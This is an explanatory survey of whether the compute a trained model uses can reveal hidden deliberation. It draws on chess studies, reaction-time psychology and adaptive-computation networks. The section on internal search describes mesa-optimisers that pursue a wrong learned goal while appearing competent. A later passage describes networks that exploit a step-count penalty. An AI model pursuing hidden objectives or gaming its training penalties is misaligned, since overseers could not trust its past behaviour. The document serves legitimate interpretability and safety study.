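# Can variable compute use reveal hidden deliberation in trained models?

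## What is deliberation in a trained model, and why might compute use reveal it?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, deliberation is a decision process that generates candidate proposals, evaluates them and acts on the result. A reaction produces one output directly and would not have considered another. A trained model might work in either way, and observers can seldom tell which from its answers alone. Weighing several options should take more computation ("compute") than producing one. If so, an observer may be able to tell deliberation from reaction by measuring how much compute the model uses on each decision, without deciphering its inner workings.

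Chess players can choose a move by recognising a pattern or by comparing alternatives. One player recognises a pattern at a glance and moves a knight within a second. Another, facing the same position, considers the knight move, a pawn advance and an exchange of queens, following each a few turns ahead. This player finds that the pawn advance loses a piece and the exchange gives away an advantage, and so makes the same knight move. The resulting positions are identical, and the only visible difference is how long each player took.

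Extra thinking changes which moves chess players choose. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and had them talk through their choice. The players chose the first move they had mentioned 45% of the time. Stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the difficult ones. Final choices were better than the first moves mentioned, especially in difficult positions. However, *Intuition in chess* points out that players in such studies typically study the position for a couple of minutes before naming any move, so a "first" idea may already reflect a good deal of thought.

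### Proposing, evaluating, acting

The definitions above come from the researcher Oliver Sourbut, whose *Deliberation Everywhere* (2022) applies them to examples ranging from rusting iron to parliaments. He splits deliberation into three steps. The process first *proposes* candidate actions, answers or plans. It then *promotes*, or evaluates, them by raising or lowering each candidate's standing according to some criterion. Last, it *acts* on the outcome, in the simplest case by carrying out the candidate with the highest standing. A reaction is the special case with exactly one candidate, so there is nothing to evaluate and the process goes straight from proposing to acting. Whether a process deliberates depends on which candidates it could have considered, so a player who checks only one good move has still deliberated if they would have dropped it had it failed.

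Natural selection deliberates, in Sourbut's sense, because mutations supply proposals and survival evaluates them, whereas a thermostat only reacts. Sourbut compares natural selection with gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. Each step of gradient descent is a reaction, since it calculates one direction in which to adjust the network and adjusts it that way. That one proposal is so good that, over many steps, gradient descent performs about as well as natural selection with far fewer resources, so good results are not a sign of deliberation.

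What counts as deliberation is less clear than the definitions suggest. Sourbut counts a program that scores a fixed list of actions and picks the top one as deliberating "in a very basic way", and on that reading a language model deliberates whenever it ranks the possible next words. But designers built that ranking in, and it uses the same amount of compute every time. The harder case is a network that has learned in training to propose and evaluate options internally, though nobody programmed it to. In 2022, Sourbut thought it was unclear whether any artificial system had learned to do this.

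### Where a language model spends its compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as a stack of layers, each made of simple connected units that transform their input. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that the network makes fewer mistakes. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass produces one token, which is added to the input for the next pass. Every pass uses the same number of layers, so a standard model does about as much computation to finish "two plus two is" as to write down the decisive move of a chess game.

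Such a model can vary the number of passes. Its chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* credits reasoning models with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. Test-time compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it.

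Hidden deliberation could therefore happen within one forward pass, with candidates and their evaluations represented in the activations of successive layers. It could also happen across many passes, with the tokens carrying intermediate results forward.

### Working an answer out, or reading it off

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge draws a distinction that links deliberation to compute. Direct optimisation works out an answer to each problem as it arises. His standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to build a tree of possible continuations from the current position and pick the best move found. In amortised optimisation, developers gather many solved problems beforehand and train a function to map problems to solutions, so a new problem takes only a single forward pass. The term is borrowed from accounting, because the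 large amount of compute used in training is spread over many later uses that each need little.

Amortised methods can solve recurring, similar problems many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary optimisation (Amos, 2022, *Tutorial on amortized optimization*). *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies this idea to language models, explicitly as an analogy. It treats a short correct answer as the result of deliberation already done during training, and test-time compute as deliberation that the model repeats for every query. The short answer resembles an example in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, in which a chess grandmaster with one second per move runs no real search but relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching.

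Direct optimisation by tree search is clearly deliberation, and a pure learned mapping is clearly a reaction. But a method can work out an answer on the spot without comparing candidates. Inverting a matrix to fit a line through data does this, and it takes longer for bigger problems.

Millidge's distinction implies that a direct optimiser's performance should rise with run-time compute, while an amortised optimiser's should stay flat. Suppose a chess program has about thirty legal moves to consider at every turn. Looking two turns ahead means examining some 900 lines of play, and looking four ahead means 810,000. Searching deeper brings the program's choice closer to the best move, so a direct optimiser should keep improving with more time, though each extra turn of depth takes about thirty times as much compute. An amortised optimiser can't use extra time once its forward pass has ended,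 so more compute helps it only in training. Millidge argues that even unlimited training compute would give it only the best possible summary of the solutions it had seen, whereas a direct optimiser with unlimited compute would find the optimum.

Language models that generate text at length do perform better with more compute. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than thirty billion tokens with eight open models and found that the best attainable performance rose steadily with the amount of compute, although no single strategy for using it was best in every case. This improvement need not come from direct optimisation alone. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, starts its search from a learned guess about good moves and cuts it short with a learned estimate of who is winning. Millidge expects advanced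 AI to be a hybrid of this sort, mostly amortised, and thinks people are hybrids too.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that a rational agent should judge whether each computation is worth doing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) restates their rule. A computation's value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus a penalty for the time or energy used, and the agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has positive value. A process that controls its own effort this way will think longest where thinking is most likely to improve the decision. It will often answer easy questions at once, as a reaction would.

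### Why internal search matters

Whether a system searches depends on its internal structure and may not be apparent from its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well without optimising anything. The paper calls a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective of its own.

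The worry is that a trained system may pursue the wrong goal in new situations. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects, navigating as skilfully as before. Tests in the original mazes would not have revealed this. Millidge adds that a direct optimiser with enough compute can behave in a way that "diverges arbitrarily from its previous behaviour", whereas an amortised system tends to stay near what it did in training and goes wrong by generalising badly. Past good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about a direct optimiser, so anyone relying on it would want to know which kind of system they have.

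### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when it would. Let training have a total of P bits of optimising power, where one bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Let the environment contain N situations, each of which needs a different policy. If the trained network applies x bits of search when it runs, and building that ability costs training f(x) bits, then the optimising power behind each decision is

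(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to spread whatever effort it doesn't use to build search over all N situations, while run-time search goes entirely into the one at hand. Another bit of search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training effort, so varied environments favour search. Pressure to compress may also favour search, since a short program that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of turns for one long maze. Pressure to finish quickly has the opposite effect because it rewards heuristics worked out in advance.

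Ivan Vendrov uses that pressure to argue the opposing case in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He argues that search looks simple only if you ignore the time and memory it needs to run. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, which he pictures as at most 50 serial steps with 100 kilobytes of working memory, so any capacity the network uses to examine candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. He expects trained networks to be closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics, except on tasks that offer no shortcuts, such as random mazes.

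John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that critics had the wrong picture of search. People planning a trip to the shops find the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour, solve for that, and fill in the rest, rather than listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. This kind of search takes far less computation, and because it breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same form, one compact routine can serve many purposes. Vendrov accepted much of this and wrote that he now found inner search substantially more likely. But he held that the argument from repeated subproblems applied only to networks that can run the same machinery repeatedly, which a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot do within a forward pass. *Searching for Search* (2022) lists much the same considerations on both sides and suggests that studying networks' internals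 directly could settle the matter.

Arguments from principle have not settled whether trained models deliberate. Vendrov's argument is strongest for a single forward pass, where the compute budget is fixed. It is weaker for a reasoning model, which can write thousands of tokens before it answers and so can run the same layers thousands of times. The answer may also lie somewhere in between. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, and no clear threshold at which optimisation begins.

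### Spent, needed, and decisive

"How much compute did the decision take?" can mean three things. Compute used is the total before the process acted. Compute needed is the least it could have used and still given the same answer. Compute that changed the answer is the part that replaced one leading candidate answer with another.

Suppose a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens and then answers "B". If it is forced to answer after 300 tokens, it also gives "B", but if it is forced to answer immediately, it gives "A". The model therefore needed at most 300 of the 2,000 tokens, and its answer changed somewhere within those 300. If its immediate answer had also been "B", it would have written 2,000 tokens without needing any of them, and its answer would not have changed. It might still have compared several answers along the way and found "B" the best each time. Long division, by contrast, needs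 every step but never involves weighing one answer against another.

The largest measurement of the gap comes from human chess players. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses the chess program Stockfish to analyse more than 12 million online games. For each position, the paper compares the move Stockfish prefers after its shallowest search with the move it prefers after a search to depth 15. The benefit of computation is how much the second move raises the chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search. If both searches favour the same move, the benefit is zero.

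Players thought longer where the benefit of thinking was larger. In ten-minute games, moves took about 6.7 seconds longer on average at a benefit of 0.4 than at zero. But thinking time also varied among positions where the benefit was exactly zero, meaning that deeper search would not have changed the choice. In those positions, players took longer when several moves looked so close that a player could not have known beforehand that the first choice would stay the same. Their thinking time tracked whether more thought might have changed the move.

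Researchers can apply four kinds of measure to trained networks: the number of steps taken by networks that choose when to stop, the point at which an early exit would first give the final answer, the gain from extra thinking time, and the length of the written reasoning.

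## How can a system deliberate without taking longer?

A system that deliberates can be as quick as one that reacts. Its first proposal may be good enough to accept, or it may evaluate several proposals at once. Sourbut illustrates quick acceptance with least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Suppose an analyst wants to predict house prices from floor area, age and distance to the nearest station. The best weights for these three measurements have an exact formula,

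b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of measurements, y is the list of prices and the exponent −1 means inverting a matrix. The analyst recognises the type of problem, remembers the formula, judges that it will work here and applies it. In Sourbut's terms, remembering the formula is a proposal and judging it suitable is an evaluation. A practised analyst gets both right and never needs a second idea.

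Inverting the matrix involves no weighing of alternatives, so any deliberation lies in the decision to use the formula. An analyst who checks whether the formula suits the problem would sometimes look for another method. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so a problem with 100,000 variables takes about a trillion times as much work as one with ten. The formula also fails if two columns carry the same information, such as floor area in square metres and again in square feet, because the matrix then has no inverse. An analyst who applies the formula by rote would start inverting even in these cases.

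### One candidate, or only ever one?

Sourbut offers this example as a case of deliberation, but the analyst considered exactly one candidate. This fits poorly with Sourbut's own definition, under which a reaction is a deliberation with "identically one candidate proposal".

The conflict disappears if "identically" describes the process rather than a single occasion. In Sourbut's formal version, the proposing step takes the current situation and returns a probability distribution over sets of proposals. A process reacts if it could only have produced one candidate. The analyst deliberates, like the chess player who checks only one good move, because both would have looked for another candidate if the first had failed.

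If we treat the whole decision as one unit, a loop that can reject a candidate and fetch another deliberates, even when it runs only once. The whole decision is the sensible unit for an observer who measures compute, because they see one answer and one total for all of it. Under Sourbut's definition, the loop could also be described as a series of reactions, each ending in "act" or "try again", because a deliberation happens within one "moment", and the length of a moment depends on how the system is described.

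One program for fitting lines might always invert the matrix, while another first compares the number of variables with a limit and switches method above it. On the house prices, both invert the same small matrix and return the same weights, but the second does one extra comparison among hundreds of operations. An observer who knew exactly how many operations inversion alone takes could look for that comparison. Without that baseline, no measurement on small problems will distinguish the programs, although they behave quite differently on large ones. If the limit were so high that no input could exceed it, the check would do nothing and the second program would be a reaction too.

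### How often a second proposal appears

A simple model shows roughly how well good proposals can hide deliberation. Suppose a system draws proposals one at a time and acts on the first that passes evaluation, and each proposal passes independently with probability p. The chance that it needs exactly k proposals is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, so the mean number of proposals is 1/p and the variance is (1 − p)/p². A reaction always uses one proposal, so its variance is zero.

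If each decision independently has probability p of stopping at the first proposal, the chance that n decisions in a row all do so is pⁿ. An observer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one second proposal must therefore watch enough decisions for pⁿ to fall to 0.05.

| Chance that a proposal passes (p) | Mean number of proposals | Variance | Decisions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a second proposal |
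|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 2,995 |

At p = 0.99, the system uses only 1% more proposals than a reaction would, and an observer needs about 299 decisions to be fairly sure of seeing at least one retry. This assumes the observer can count proposals without error. An observer with only a noisy total, such as seconds or tokens, will need many more decisions.

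Training makes the problem worse. As a network learns to make better first proposals, it has fewer bad ones to reject, and each tenfold cut in the failure rate makes an observer wait about ten times as long to see a rejection. A network whose first proposals are excellent has done most of the work of deciding during training, but it may still have the machinery for rejecting a bad one.

Unfamiliar inputs can make deliberation detectable again. If they lower p from 0.99 to 0.5, the mean rises from 1.01 proposals to 2, and five decisions are enough to reveal a second attempt. A purely reactive system would still make one proposal per decision, but it would make more mistakes. The test fails if the system judges proposals as poorly as it makes them on unfamiliar inputs. It will then accept bad first proposals, so p will stay high and the system will look purely reactive.

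The model also assumes that p is the same for every input, which is unlikely. Suppose 99 of every 100 inputs have p = 0.99 and the other has p = 0.1. The mean is then 1.1 proposals, the same as for a system with p of about 0.91 on every input. But the uneven system needs more than ten proposals about once in 290 decisions, and the even one about once in 26 billion. This difference would show up fairly soon in a record of each decision, but not in an average over many decisions.

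### Reactions that take longer

Conversely, a system can compute for a long or variable time without deliberating. Consider a program that halves its error at every step and stops once the error is below 0.001. Starting from an error of 1, it needs 10 steps, since 1/2¹⁰ is just under 0.001. Starting from an error of 1,000, it needs 20. Deliberation might also use more compute on the harder input, but this program holds only one candidate answer at a time and never compares alternatives.

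The program doesn't have to check its error after each step. If it can read its starting error from the input, it can calculate the number of steps beforehand and run them without checking anything. It will still take 10 steps on one input and 20 on the other, because the second starts further from the answer. Even if each check counts as evaluating the current answer, and each answer the program improves on counts as a rejected proposal, the difference in steps doesn't depend on the checks.

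Sourbut calls a reaction that repeats in this way a controller, a category that includes both thermostats and much more capable systems. Many ordinary computations also vary in how long they take, for equally simple reasons. Adding up a longer column of figures takes more time, and copying out a longer word takes more keystrokes.

So a deliberating system can take the same time on nearly every input, and a reacting system can take twice as long on hard inputs as on easy ones. An observer who knows only how much compute a decision took can't tell whether the system deliberated or reacted.

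### Reading thought from response times

Psychologists have used the duration of thought to study it since the nineteenth century, and anyone who counts a model's steps or tokens can make the same mistakes they did. In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), Donders measured the duration of mental operations that nobody could observe directly, using a subtraction method that compares two tasks differing by a single operation. Suppose people take 220 milliseconds to press a key when a light of any colour comes on, and 300 milliseconds when they must press one key for red and another for green. The 80-millisecond difference would be the time needed to tell the colours apart and choose a key.

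The method depends on the added operation leaving everything else unchanged. If people also prepare differently when they expect to choose, the measured difference includes the effect of that preparation. For the same reason, the method would be hard to apply to the two line-fitting programs. They differ in compute by the amount the check uses, but measuring that amount requires a version of the same system without the check, which a trained network doesn't come with.

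Most current theories of quick decisions involve an accumulation of evidence. In a drift diffusion model, the best known of them, evidence arrives as a noisy stream and moves a running total towards one of two thresholds, one for each option. The decision is made when the total reaches either threshold. Let the total drift towards the better option at rate v, with one unit of random variance per unit of time, and place the thresholds at +a and −a. The mean decision time is

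(a/v) · tanh(av),

which becomes a² when v is zero. With a = 1, the mean time is 1 when neither option is better, 0.76 when v = 1 and 0.33 when v = 3. The better option wins 50%, 88% and 99.8% of the time respectively. An easy decision is therefore three times as fast as a hard one, although the mechanism hasn't changed at all. It weighs two candidates on every occasion, including the quick ones.

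### Are fast choices intuitive?

Psychologists often call fast, effortless choices intuitive and slow, effortful ones deliberative. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) argues that speed alone doesn't show that a choice was intuitive, because people also choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Generosity therefore isn't necessarily intuitive just because people make generous choices faster than selfish ones, as some have inferred. Similarly, people offered fine ales and cheap bourbons will choose ale quickly, but they will choose bourbon quickly if the bourbons are fine and the ales cheap, so neither result shows which drink they favour by instinct.

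Krajbich and colleagues first tested this with a dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and a stranger. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds on average and generous ones 3,100, a statistically significant difference that would usually be taken as a sign that selfishness is intuitive. Participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often someone did so, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones. People who chose each option about equally often showed almost no difference. The researchers then estimated how much each person valued the two options. Selfish and generous choices took the same time once they accounted for the gap in value.

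The choice of which trials to analyze can even create a difference in response times. In a second data set, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. Across all 216 choices, response times for immediate and delayed rewards did not differ significantly. When Krajbich and colleagues analyzed only the 140 of these choices in which the immediate money was comparatively attractive, the times did differ significantly (1,152 versus 1,257 milliseconds).

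Krajbich and colleagues' most direct test was a public-goods game. Each player in a group of four receives 40 units of money and decides how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Rand, Greene and Nowak had used a version in which each unit contributed returned 0.5 units to every member of the group. They had found that faster players contributed more, and had concluded that cooperation was intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues repeated the game with 175 people at that rate and two others, so that the return on contributing ranged from poor to good.

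| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Contribution by the faster half | Contribution by the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Changing the payoffs was enough to make cooperation look either intuitive or calculated. The faster half contributed more only at a rate of 0.9, where contributing was the more attractive choice. At 0.3 they contributed less, and at 0.5 the difference was not statistically significant. If cooperation were the fast response, the faster half should have contributed more at every rate.

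Even the quicker choices in the dictator game took nearly three seconds, which is enough time to compare two sums of money. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, also reports a warning from Myrseth and Wollbrant that the faster of two responses may still be slow enough to involve deliberate thought.

Response times can still be useful despite these results. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse*, reply that the critique applies to theories that label particular answers as intuitive or deliberative, and that many researchers had already abandoned those theories. They point to experiments by De Neys and Glumicic, who told people, for instance, that a man came from a group of almost all nurses, and then described him in a way that suggested a doctor. Most people relied on the description,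 but they took about five seconds longer to answer than when the description agreed with the make-up of the group.

Those five seconds are better evidence than a difference between fast and slow answers, because the experimenters created the conflict and compared the same answer with and without it. People seem to have noticed the competing evidence and taken longer because of it, even though it didn't change their answer. Chess players can also deliberate for a long time over moves they would have chosen anyway.

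The delay doesn't show that a separate deliberative process had started. Pennycook and colleagues concede that an accumulation model can also explain it, since conflicting evidence slows the approach to a threshold. But they think another result favours their own account, in which people first detect a conflict and then override their first answer. When the make-up of the group was less extreme, 700 to 300 rather than 995 to 5, the delay shrank for people who followed the description but not for those who followed the numbers. In their view, some people who followed the description now failed to notice any conflict, while those who followed the numbers still had to override the same stereotype. An accumulation model would have to explain why the change affected the delay for one answer and not the other.

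### Slower on instruction

If deliberation is a distinct process, telling people to deliberate should reveal it. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive*, asked 128 people to make 60 choices each between two stocks, using the advice of four experts with stated records of accuracy. They told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take its time. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds per choice and chose the better stock 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group.

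Forst and Glöckner then asked which of several models best explained each person's choices, timing and confidence together. Some models follow explicit rules, such as adding up the experts' weighted opinions, or trusting the most accurate expert who favours one stock over the other. Another is a network with a node for each stock and each expert. Activation spreads back and forth among the nodes, strengthening one stock's node and weakening the other's, until the network settles. The number of updates it needs to settle gives the predicted decision time.

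The network was the best model for most people in each group, and for 59% overall. Telling people to reflect did not detectably shift them towards step-by-step rules. People also took longer when the experts disagreed than when they agreed, even though there were always four experts. A rule that works through every opinion in turn would predict equal times.

This network deliberates under the definitions used for trained models, because it holds two candidates and raises or lowers the standing of each. It does so both for the people told to be intuitive and for those told to reflect. The second group took about two-thirds longer, but that need not mean they switched from reacting to deliberating. They may just have waited for a clearer winner before answering, which would be like moving the thresholds of an accumulation model further apart. However, the absence of a detectable shift among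 128 people doesn't prove that both groups used the same process, and a comparison of models can only identify the best of those tested.

### Weighing several options at once

A system can also deliberate quickly by evaluating its candidates in parallel. If each evaluation takes the same fixed time and they don't slow each other down, evaluating eight candidates takes as long as evaluating one. This raises the question of whether response times can distinguish parallel from serial processing, in which each evaluation starts only after the previous one finishes.

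In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. Their response time rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and he concluded that they were checking the items one by one. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that a parallel process can produce the same line. Suppose a serial process takes 40 milliseconds per item, so that five items take 200. A parallel process that divides a fixed capacity among all five items could work on each at a fifth of full speed and also finish after 200 milliseconds. The two processes would take the same time for lists of any length.

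A parallel process can also slow down without dividing its capacity. Suppose that every item gets full capacity and takes 40 milliseconds on average, but that the times vary randomly according to an exponential distribution, under which an unfinished item is always equally likely to finish in the next instant. The process has to wait for its slowest item, which tends to take longer when there are more items. On average, one item takes 40 milliseconds, two take 60, four take 83 and eight take 109. Each further item adds less time than the one before, so the graph of time against number of items curves. Sternberg's straight line did count against parallel processes of this kind, but Townsend notes that it did not count against the large class with limited capacity.

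A rising line therefore shows only that capacity is limited. A flat one is more informative, because a serial process can't easily handle eight items in the time it needs for one. Townsend complains that researchers paid too little attention to this asymmetry and kept treating straight rising lines as proof of serial processing decades after the flaw was known. Similarly, if a trained model's compute rises steadily with the number of options in a question, the model may be considering them in turn, considering them together with limited capacity, or just reading a longer question.

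Better experiments can often distinguish serial from parallel processing. In one method, people see displays that contain either only targets or no targets, and say whether a target is present. A serial process takes the same time however many targets there are, because the first item it checks is a target, which is enough to answer "yes". A parallel process with ample capacity gets faster with more targets, since any of them may finish first. With the exponential times above, the average would fall from 40 milliseconds for one target to 20 for two and 10 for four.

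Another method limits the time by showing five items together for 200 milliseconds in one condition and each item alone for 200 milliseconds in another. A serial process can spend only 40 milliseconds on each item in the first condition, so it should make more mistakes there. A parallel process has 200 milliseconds per item in both conditions. Studies that Townsend reviews mostly found parallel processing with both methods.

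A third method makes two parts of a task harder, separately and then together. If the parts run one after the other, the two delays should add up. If they run side by side and both must finish, the combined delay should be smaller than the sum, because some of one delay passes while the other part is still running. In all three methods, the experimenter changes something and compares the resulting times or mistakes with those expected under each mechanism. Townsend warns that the answers may still apply only to the particular task tested, because small changes to a task in psychology often alter the result.

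### The shape of the times

Average response times can make a parallel search look serial. In *Serial and Parallel Attentive Visual Searches*, Sung examined the distribution of times people took to search a display for a target. Average times rose with the number of items in all three experiments, which researchers had often taken as a sign of serial search. However, the full distributions pointed to parallel processing in two of them. Only the experiment with a very difficult discrimination and a very steep rise in search time gave evidence of serial search.

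van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional signatures of computation*, apply the idea more broadly. They propose identifying how a system computes from the distribution of its computation times, without looking inside it. They asked people to find a small face, seven pixels by seven, hidden in an image of random black and white pixels. The images ranged from 400 pixels to nearly 320,000. To remove the time spent drawing the image and moving the mouse, they subtracted the time that people needed to find a bright pink version of the face, much as Donders might have done.

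They compared the human times with those of three models. Two are drift diffusion models that keep a running estimate of the chance that the face is at each location. One samples locations at random, and the other always samples the location with the highest current estimate. The third is a small neural network that processes one random patch of the image at a time. If it detects something like the face, it processes the same patch again. If it detects the face again, it checks whether the location is correct, and otherwise it moves on to another random patch, with no memory of where it has been.

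Average search time rose roughly linearly with image size for the human data and for all three models. The slopes differed, but comparing them was of little use because nobody knows how many seconds a model's step should represent. The distributions of search times were more useful for telling the models apart. To compare their shapes, van Valkenhoef and colleagues divided each time by the size of the image and rescaled each model's times to fit each person. The neural network came closest to the human pattern of many short searches and a long tail of slow ones, followed by the guided diffusion model and then the random one. Two statistical measures gave the same order.

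The human data are limited. The human results on scaling and the illustrated shape of the distribution come from 1,398 trials by one participant. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues left that person out of the ranking, which uses the other 93 participants, with about 171 trials each. That is too few to estimate a distribution at any one image size, so they pooled all sizes, assuming that time grows in proportion to size. If some people slow down more than proportionally on large images, pooling would distort the shape of their distribution. Some participants were also recruited through quantum physics groups and a mental calculation competition, so the sample may not be typical.

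The choice of models matters more for detecting deliberation, because all three models deliberate. The diffusion models raise and lower the standing of every location as evidence comes in, while the neural network proposes one patch at a time and rejects those that fail its checks. The distributions therefore distinguished between ways of deliberating. The comparison didn't include a model that reacts without deliberating, so we don't know whether one would have fitted as well or better. The neural network came closest of the three, but it may still not describe human search accurately.

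van Valkenhoef and colleagues suggest using their method on large AI systems, whose internal organisation is hard to observe. They acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions, and that a system which combines several mechanisms may produce an ambiguous one. Serial and parallel processes supply a clear example. Let a serial process finish items at random with an average gap of 40 milliseconds, and let a parallel process divide the same total capacity among whatever items remain. If the times are exponential, the gaps between successive finishes follow exactly the same distribution in both. Their total times then match in every respect, and not only on average. Townsend cites theorems, some of them his own, that establish equivalences between wide classes of serial and parallel models.

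A reaction can match a deliberation's distribution of times just as exactly. A system that accepts each proposal with probability 0.5 uses one proposal in half of its decisions, two in a quarter, three in an eighth, and so on. If half of the inputs to the program that halves its error until it falls below 0.001 start with an error between 0.001 and 0.002, a quarter between 0.002 and 0.004, an eighth between 0.004 and 0.008, and so on, the program takes one step on half of its inputs, two on a quarter, and three on an eighth. No number of recorded times, however precise, would distinguish the two.

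If the deliberating system generates proposals at random, an observer could distinguish it from the program by repeating a single input, because the system's number of steps would vary while the program's would stay the same. If the system always generates the same proposals in the same order, repetition would not distinguish them, and the observer would have to intervene, for example by making the first proposal fail.

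## Do networks that choose when to stop spend more steps on harder decisions?

Networks that choose when to stop mostly use more steps on harder arithmetic and logic puzzles. The link between difficulty and step count is much weaker on ordinary text, and in both cases the number of steps depends heavily on settings that the designer chose. These networks are convenient to study because they apply the same layers repeatedly until a stopping rule ends the process, so an observer can count steps instead of timing a response and guessing how much of the time went on the decision.

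### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave networks a way to learn how many steps to take. At each step, the network updates its internal state and produces a provisional output and a halting value between 0 and 1. It stops once the running total of the halting values reaches a threshold, which Graves set at 0.99.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total goes from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.2, so the network stops at step 3. Its final output is a weighted average of the three provisional outputs. The first two weights are the halting values 0.3 and 0.5, and the last is the remainder, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the weights sum to 1. If the provisional outputs were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the final output would be 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.54.

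Training has to discourage long computations, because otherwise the network would run for as long as it could. Graves therefore defined a ponder cost, the number of steps plus the remainder, which is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 in this case. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the ponder cost, where τ is a penalty the designer chooses. The ponder cost includes the remainder because the number of steps changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero between them. If the second halting value rises from 0.5 to 0.68, the remainder shrinks to 0.02 and the ponder cost falls to 3.02. At 0.69 the total reaches the threshold after two steps, and the ponder cost drops to 2 + 0.7 = 2.7.

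Graves tested the method on parity, where the network receives up to 64 binary digits at once and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Networks limited to one step got nearly 40% of cases wrong, against 50% for guessing. With a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In the successful networks with intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits, and faster when the penalty was smaller. Networks with too high a penalty took about the same number of steps on every input and made more mistakes on the long ones. An observer might conclude that one of these networks adapts its effort to the problem and another doesn't, although their designs differ only in the penalty, τ. Even at the same low penalty, networks trained from different random weights learned correct solutions that took very different numbers of steps.

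The networks did not always spend more steps on harder inputs. In a task that chained together one to ten logic gates, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, the easiest case. On an addition task, the most efficient networks took about one step per digit, like a child doing long addition, which involves no weighing of alternatives. When predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the networks took extra steps at the spaces between words and even more at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps on ID numbers, which more computation would not have made predictable.

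Graves also tried treating the halting values as probabilities of stopping and penalising the expected number of steps. Some networks then produced a first halting value just below the threshold, followed by a run of zeros, which kept the expected number of steps small even though they took many. Their later outputs were so large that they still dominated the average, so these networks benefited from the extra steps with little added penalty.

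### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, turned the halting values into real chances of stopping. If λₙ is the chance that the network stops at step n, given that it has not stopped before, then the overall chance of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁).

The values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 now give a 30% chance of stopping at step 1, 35% at step 2 and 14% at step 3, which leaves 21% for later steps. The network samples a stopping step from this distribution and returns the prediction from that step, with no averaging. In training, the error at each step is weighted by pₙ. A second loss term penalises the network when its stopping distribution departs from a prior distribution whose average the designer sets.

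On parity, networks whose prior averaged ten steps settled at about three. Banino and colleagues then trained networks on inputs with up to 48 digits and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. The networks increased their steps to about five and were almost always right, whereas Graves's method did no better than chance. But the designer's choice of prior still mattered, since networks with a prior averaging about one step could not solve the task.

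PonderNet draws its stopping point at random, so it can take three steps on an input the first time and six the next. If a system generates proposals at random, repeating an input can reveal this through varying step counts, but PonderNet's step counts would vary in the same way even if it generated no proposals.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. The usual way to vary a language model's compute today is to have it write more tokens. Research on learned stopping has moved to looped language models, which use variants of both methods or simpler tests. Some work still uses Graves's rule. For example, *AdaLoop* (2026) uses it in an audio language model that runs at most eight iterations.

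### How looped language models stop

A looped or recurrent-depth language model runs each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next one, so the amount of computation in its forward pass can vary.

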